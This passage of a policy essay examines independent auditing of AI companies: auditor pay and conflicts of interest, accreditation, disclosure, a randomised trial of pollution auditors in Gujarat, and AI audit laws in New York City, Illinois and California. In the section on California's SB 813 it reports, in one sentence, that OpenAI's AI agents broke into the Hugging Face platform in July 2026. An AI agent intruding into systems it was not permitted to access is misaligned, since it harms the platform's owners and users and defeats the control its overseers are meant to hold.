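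In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding. It objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This overstates the reliance, since government institutes in the UK and the US also test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed problems those tests found.

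Changing who pays would not remove every pressure on evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has published conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions leave out evaluators' recent jobs and pending job offers, and allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, an evaluator is assessing his sister's company when she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company would not invite him back after a harsh report.

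No funding rule can fix that last problem while developers control access. Evaluators who need less access have less to fear from losing it. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". An auditor who must see a company's internal records can't risk losing that relationship unless the law guarantees access.

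### Who should define the audit?

The 2022 study's respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit or only set standards. Lam and colleagues explain that a vague law lets auditors pass almost anything, while a very detailed one can turn the audit into a checklist. They add that standards bodies can adapt more easily, but that the companies under audit may capture them.

New York's law is an example of what can happen when lawmakers require too little of auditors. BABL AI chose to add criteria on governance and risk, but a competitor could calculate only the required ratios. It is hard for an auditor to keep doing more than the law requires when clients can choose one that does less.

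Raji and colleagues suggest tying an audit to a precise legal question. An auditor could ask whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than whether it is biased. This makes the result easier to enforce, but it leaves out harms that the law doesn't yet cover. Evidence on detailed rules is mixed. A move to more rule-based procedures in Belgium reduced errors in financial audits, but other research found that overly detailed standards encourage auditors to treat audits as checklists.

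Brundage and colleagues want a specialist body to write the standards and a government to approve them. This would probably keep up with the technology better than legislation, and would give companies less control than the benchmarks Terzis and colleagues criticise. How well it worked would depend largely on who sat on the body.

### How much should auditors publish?

Most of these writers want something between full publication and complete secrecy. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Lam and colleagues would publish the result for every criterion. Raji and colleagues want a registry of all audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants, so that a company could not use a non-disclosure agreement to hide a bad result.

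Publication lets other people check the auditor. A researcher who analysed PwC's factory monitoring found that the audits had missed major violations. Other researchers and campaign groups had been unable to verify the audits because they were confidential. But publication can also cause problems. Restaurant hygiene grades, for example, became inflated and diverted inspectors from more serious hazards. The PCAOB compromises by keeping certain defects in an accounting firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

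Terzis and colleagues focus on information about the audit itself. EU rules already require auditors to attach their contract with the platform to the report, and Terzis and colleagues also want them to list the documents they requested but did not receive. This is probably the easiest kind of disclosure to defend, because it could show readers who set the limits of an audit without revealing how the software works.

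### Does accreditation raise quality or shut people out?

"Who Audits the Auditors?" raises the concern that accreditation might exclude the journalists, researchers and community groups who have exposed harmful systems. Supporters of accreditation argue that untrained auditors make poor judgements. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more consistent.

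That evidence supports training, but not necessarily a licence to practise. In several studies, stricter licensing had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants, and in another it did not improve patients' dental health. It can also leave fewer people available to do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation through a professional body, open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, which might also leave room for smaller organisations.

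Established firms have a commercial interest in how auditors are held to account. Desai (2026) took up the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in that year's White House AI deal. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited AI assurance the article discusses. The question is still fair, but a rule requiring accreditation would bring such firms customers and could keep out competitors.

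Much of the conflict disappears if only some kinds of work require accreditation. A regulator could require it of auditors who sign legally required reports or see confidential records, while leaving anyone free to test a public system and publish the results. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that researchers and civil society groups might not need accreditation for basic access if they had a "right to scrape" (to collect data from websites automatically). The conflict would return if legal protection covered only accredited auditors, because a journalist without accreditation would still risk a lawsuit.

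## What has happened where audits were required or promised

Most claims about how auditors should be paid and regulated are predictions. The best test of one comes from outside AI, in factories in western India.

### A trial of auditors' pay

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that already had many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average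 price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

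Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The problem was worse for particulates. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit, but standard audits cited only 7%. The new rules cut false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more accurately under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which risked the harshest penalties.

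Raji and colleagues cited this randomised trial in favour of a central fund, but it did not test payment alone. The researchers introduced all the changes together and cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, an auditor who expects repeat readings still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants hire their own auditors.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in at least two relevant ways. Gujarat's auditors measured quantities with legal limits, and a second team could usually repeat the measurement within a couple of weeks. A regulator could recheck a hiring tool's pass rates in much the same way if the employer kept the data, but would find it much harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that a company's safety staff have enough authority. Random assignment also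 requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, whereas Californian industry groups have called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

The trial's evidence about the old system probably carries over better to AI audits. Certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest while plants hired them and the regulator rarely checked their work. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but none of the AI laws below requires it.

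### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

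Under Local Law 144, the auditor compares groups' selection rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics applied, but the city sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can satisfy the law by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The employer can hire the auditor or rely on an audit that the tool's seller commissioned.

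The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

Few employers published anything in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5% of the employers had posted a report, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the law.

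The city's enforcement missed apparent violations of the law, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

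Relying on complaints was a weak plan from the start, since applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The record also supports O'Neil's fear of a narrow legal definition more than O'Sullivan's fear of worthless audits, because employers could avoid the law by deciding that it did not apply to them. Some audits may have been worthless too.

*AB 1405* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators, attributes the existence of many AI audit firms largely to New York's law. One of its examples is BABL AI, the employer of Lam and colleagues.

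Disclosure rules have achieved more in Europe. The Digital Services Act, which requires the yearly platform audits that Terzis and colleagues studied, also requires the largest platforms to publish their audit reports. Within a month, they must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why they haven't. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and some contained negative conclusions, so auditors were willing to fail paying clients on at least some points. But readers can't tell from a published report how many violations the auditor missed, which in Gujarat could be learned only by repeating the measurements.

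### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire outside auditors, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. California passed two related laws that September, but neither requires anyone to undergo an audit.

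| | Illinois | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | Left to the client, who may pay reasonable fees | Left to the company under assessment, which may pay market rates |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The auditor's registration details, but not the audit | The state's criteria for approving auditors, but not the audit |
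| What follows a bad finding? | Possible penalties for the violation behind it | Nothing under this law | Nothing under this law |
| When do the main duties begin? | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | The state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The yearly audit checks whether the company has met these duties.

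The law lists the subjects a plan must cover but lets the company set its own thresholds for danger. An auditor can therefore report that a company broke its own rules but has no mandate to decide whether the rules were good enough. Terzis and colleagues made a similar complaint about European platforms that draft the benchmarks for their own audits.

Illinois gives auditors much of the access that the 2022 study's respondents lacked. The company must show them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The published report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the company must describe any redactions and explain the reasons for them, as far as secrecy allows.

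The rules on payment are weaker. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company can hire someone else the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The law already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. Illinois could have used a similar levy to pay auditors, which would have been closer to Gujarat's system.

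A developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. The auditor must recommend improvements where the company has fallen short, but the law sets no deadline for adopting them. In the 2022 survey, a commitment to fix problems within a set time was what auditors most often lacked.

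### California regulates auditors first

*SB 813*, a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several California bills that began with an audit requirement and lost it, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on advanced AI models. Industry groups argued that auditors had no agreed standards and that no body held them to account. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit, not a lack of interest in audits.

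AB 1405 supplies some of those rules. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company uses to comply with California's AI laws must first join a state register. A company that voluntarily hired someone to check its compliance with the 2025 law, for example, would need a registered auditor. A journalist who tested a system's output from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, would probably not need to register, because that work does not examine internal controls.

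Registration is much weaker than accreditation. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under which auditors submit a description of their services, their procedures and any certificates they hold. They do not have to pass an examination, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules after giving them a chance to fix the problem.

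The independence rules bar auditors from checking their own work or seeking a job with the client during the audit. They also exclude anyone who held a relevant post at the client within the past year. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that provision. The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case could not accept the company's job offer during the audit but could accept it as soon as the audit ended.

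Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of AB 1405's requirements on independence and the contents of reports. If they break the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This fits the view that AI auditing should copy financial auditing. It also gives accounting firms an advantage, since they already have procedures that the state accepts, while a new AI audit firm has to build its own.

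In California, auditors must tell the client about anything they could not assess and any important gap in their access, but no one else is sure to see this disclosure. Terzis and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose similar information to the public.

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. It creates approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The state will decide how to approve them and when to suspend them after consulting working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organisations must report each year on their methods and changes in their funding.

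Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given companies much more reason to seek certification than the final law does. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that one draft made certification a defence against lawsuits over harm, and a later one created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This weaker protection makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer for a strict audit.

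California will also have to decide what counts as independence. METR investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. Under SB 813, the question is whether an auditor has any "operational or management dependence" on the company under assessment. A strict reading of that phrase could exclude an investigation like METR's, while a loose reading would let companies subsidise their own auditors.

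According to the July analysis, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic also proposes that evaluators publish their own reviews, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the report.

### The White House accord and Congress

The White House accord on AI of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so outside audits under it are promised but not required. Critics object that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor. Some of them, like Desai, have a commercial interest in a stricter definition, but the objection is valid because a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor that no regulator would approve.

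The same criticism applies to Illinois, but less strongly because a developer there faces a penalty if it hires no auditor. Illinois's law calls for "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, but it doesn't designate anyone to decide whether an auditor has them.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to retain one to check their compliance twice a year. The centre could discipline auditors and refer violations to the Attorney General. This would combine Illinois's requirement with a stronger version of California's approval system, though developers would still choose their auditors. California's governor was still calling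 for national rules that September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules require equivalent outside audits and incident reports. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it does not require anything.

### How far the 2022 study influenced these laws

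Several of these laws resemble the recommendations in "Who Audits the Auditors?". Illinois requires independent audits, partial disclosure and reports of serious incidents, and SB 813 provides for formal evaluation of auditors. New York City requires notice to job applicants, but it passed its law in 2021, before the study appeared.

Resemblance to the study's proposals is weak evidence of its influence, since many people were proposing similar things. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), does not cite the study, although it discusses ProPublica's work on COMPAS and mentions O'Neil's firm, ORCAA. Instead, it relies on a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, for an idea close to the study's. The agency recommended certifying auditors and having them "show their work so that they too are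 subject to evaluation".

The study's clearest influence is on other researchers and campaigners. The AI Now Institute cited it in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) while arguing against relying on the kind of law that Costanza-Chock and colleagues had recommended. The institute argued that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI because they could strengthen the companies they were supposed to check. Whittaker, one of the study's ten interviewees, came from the institute.
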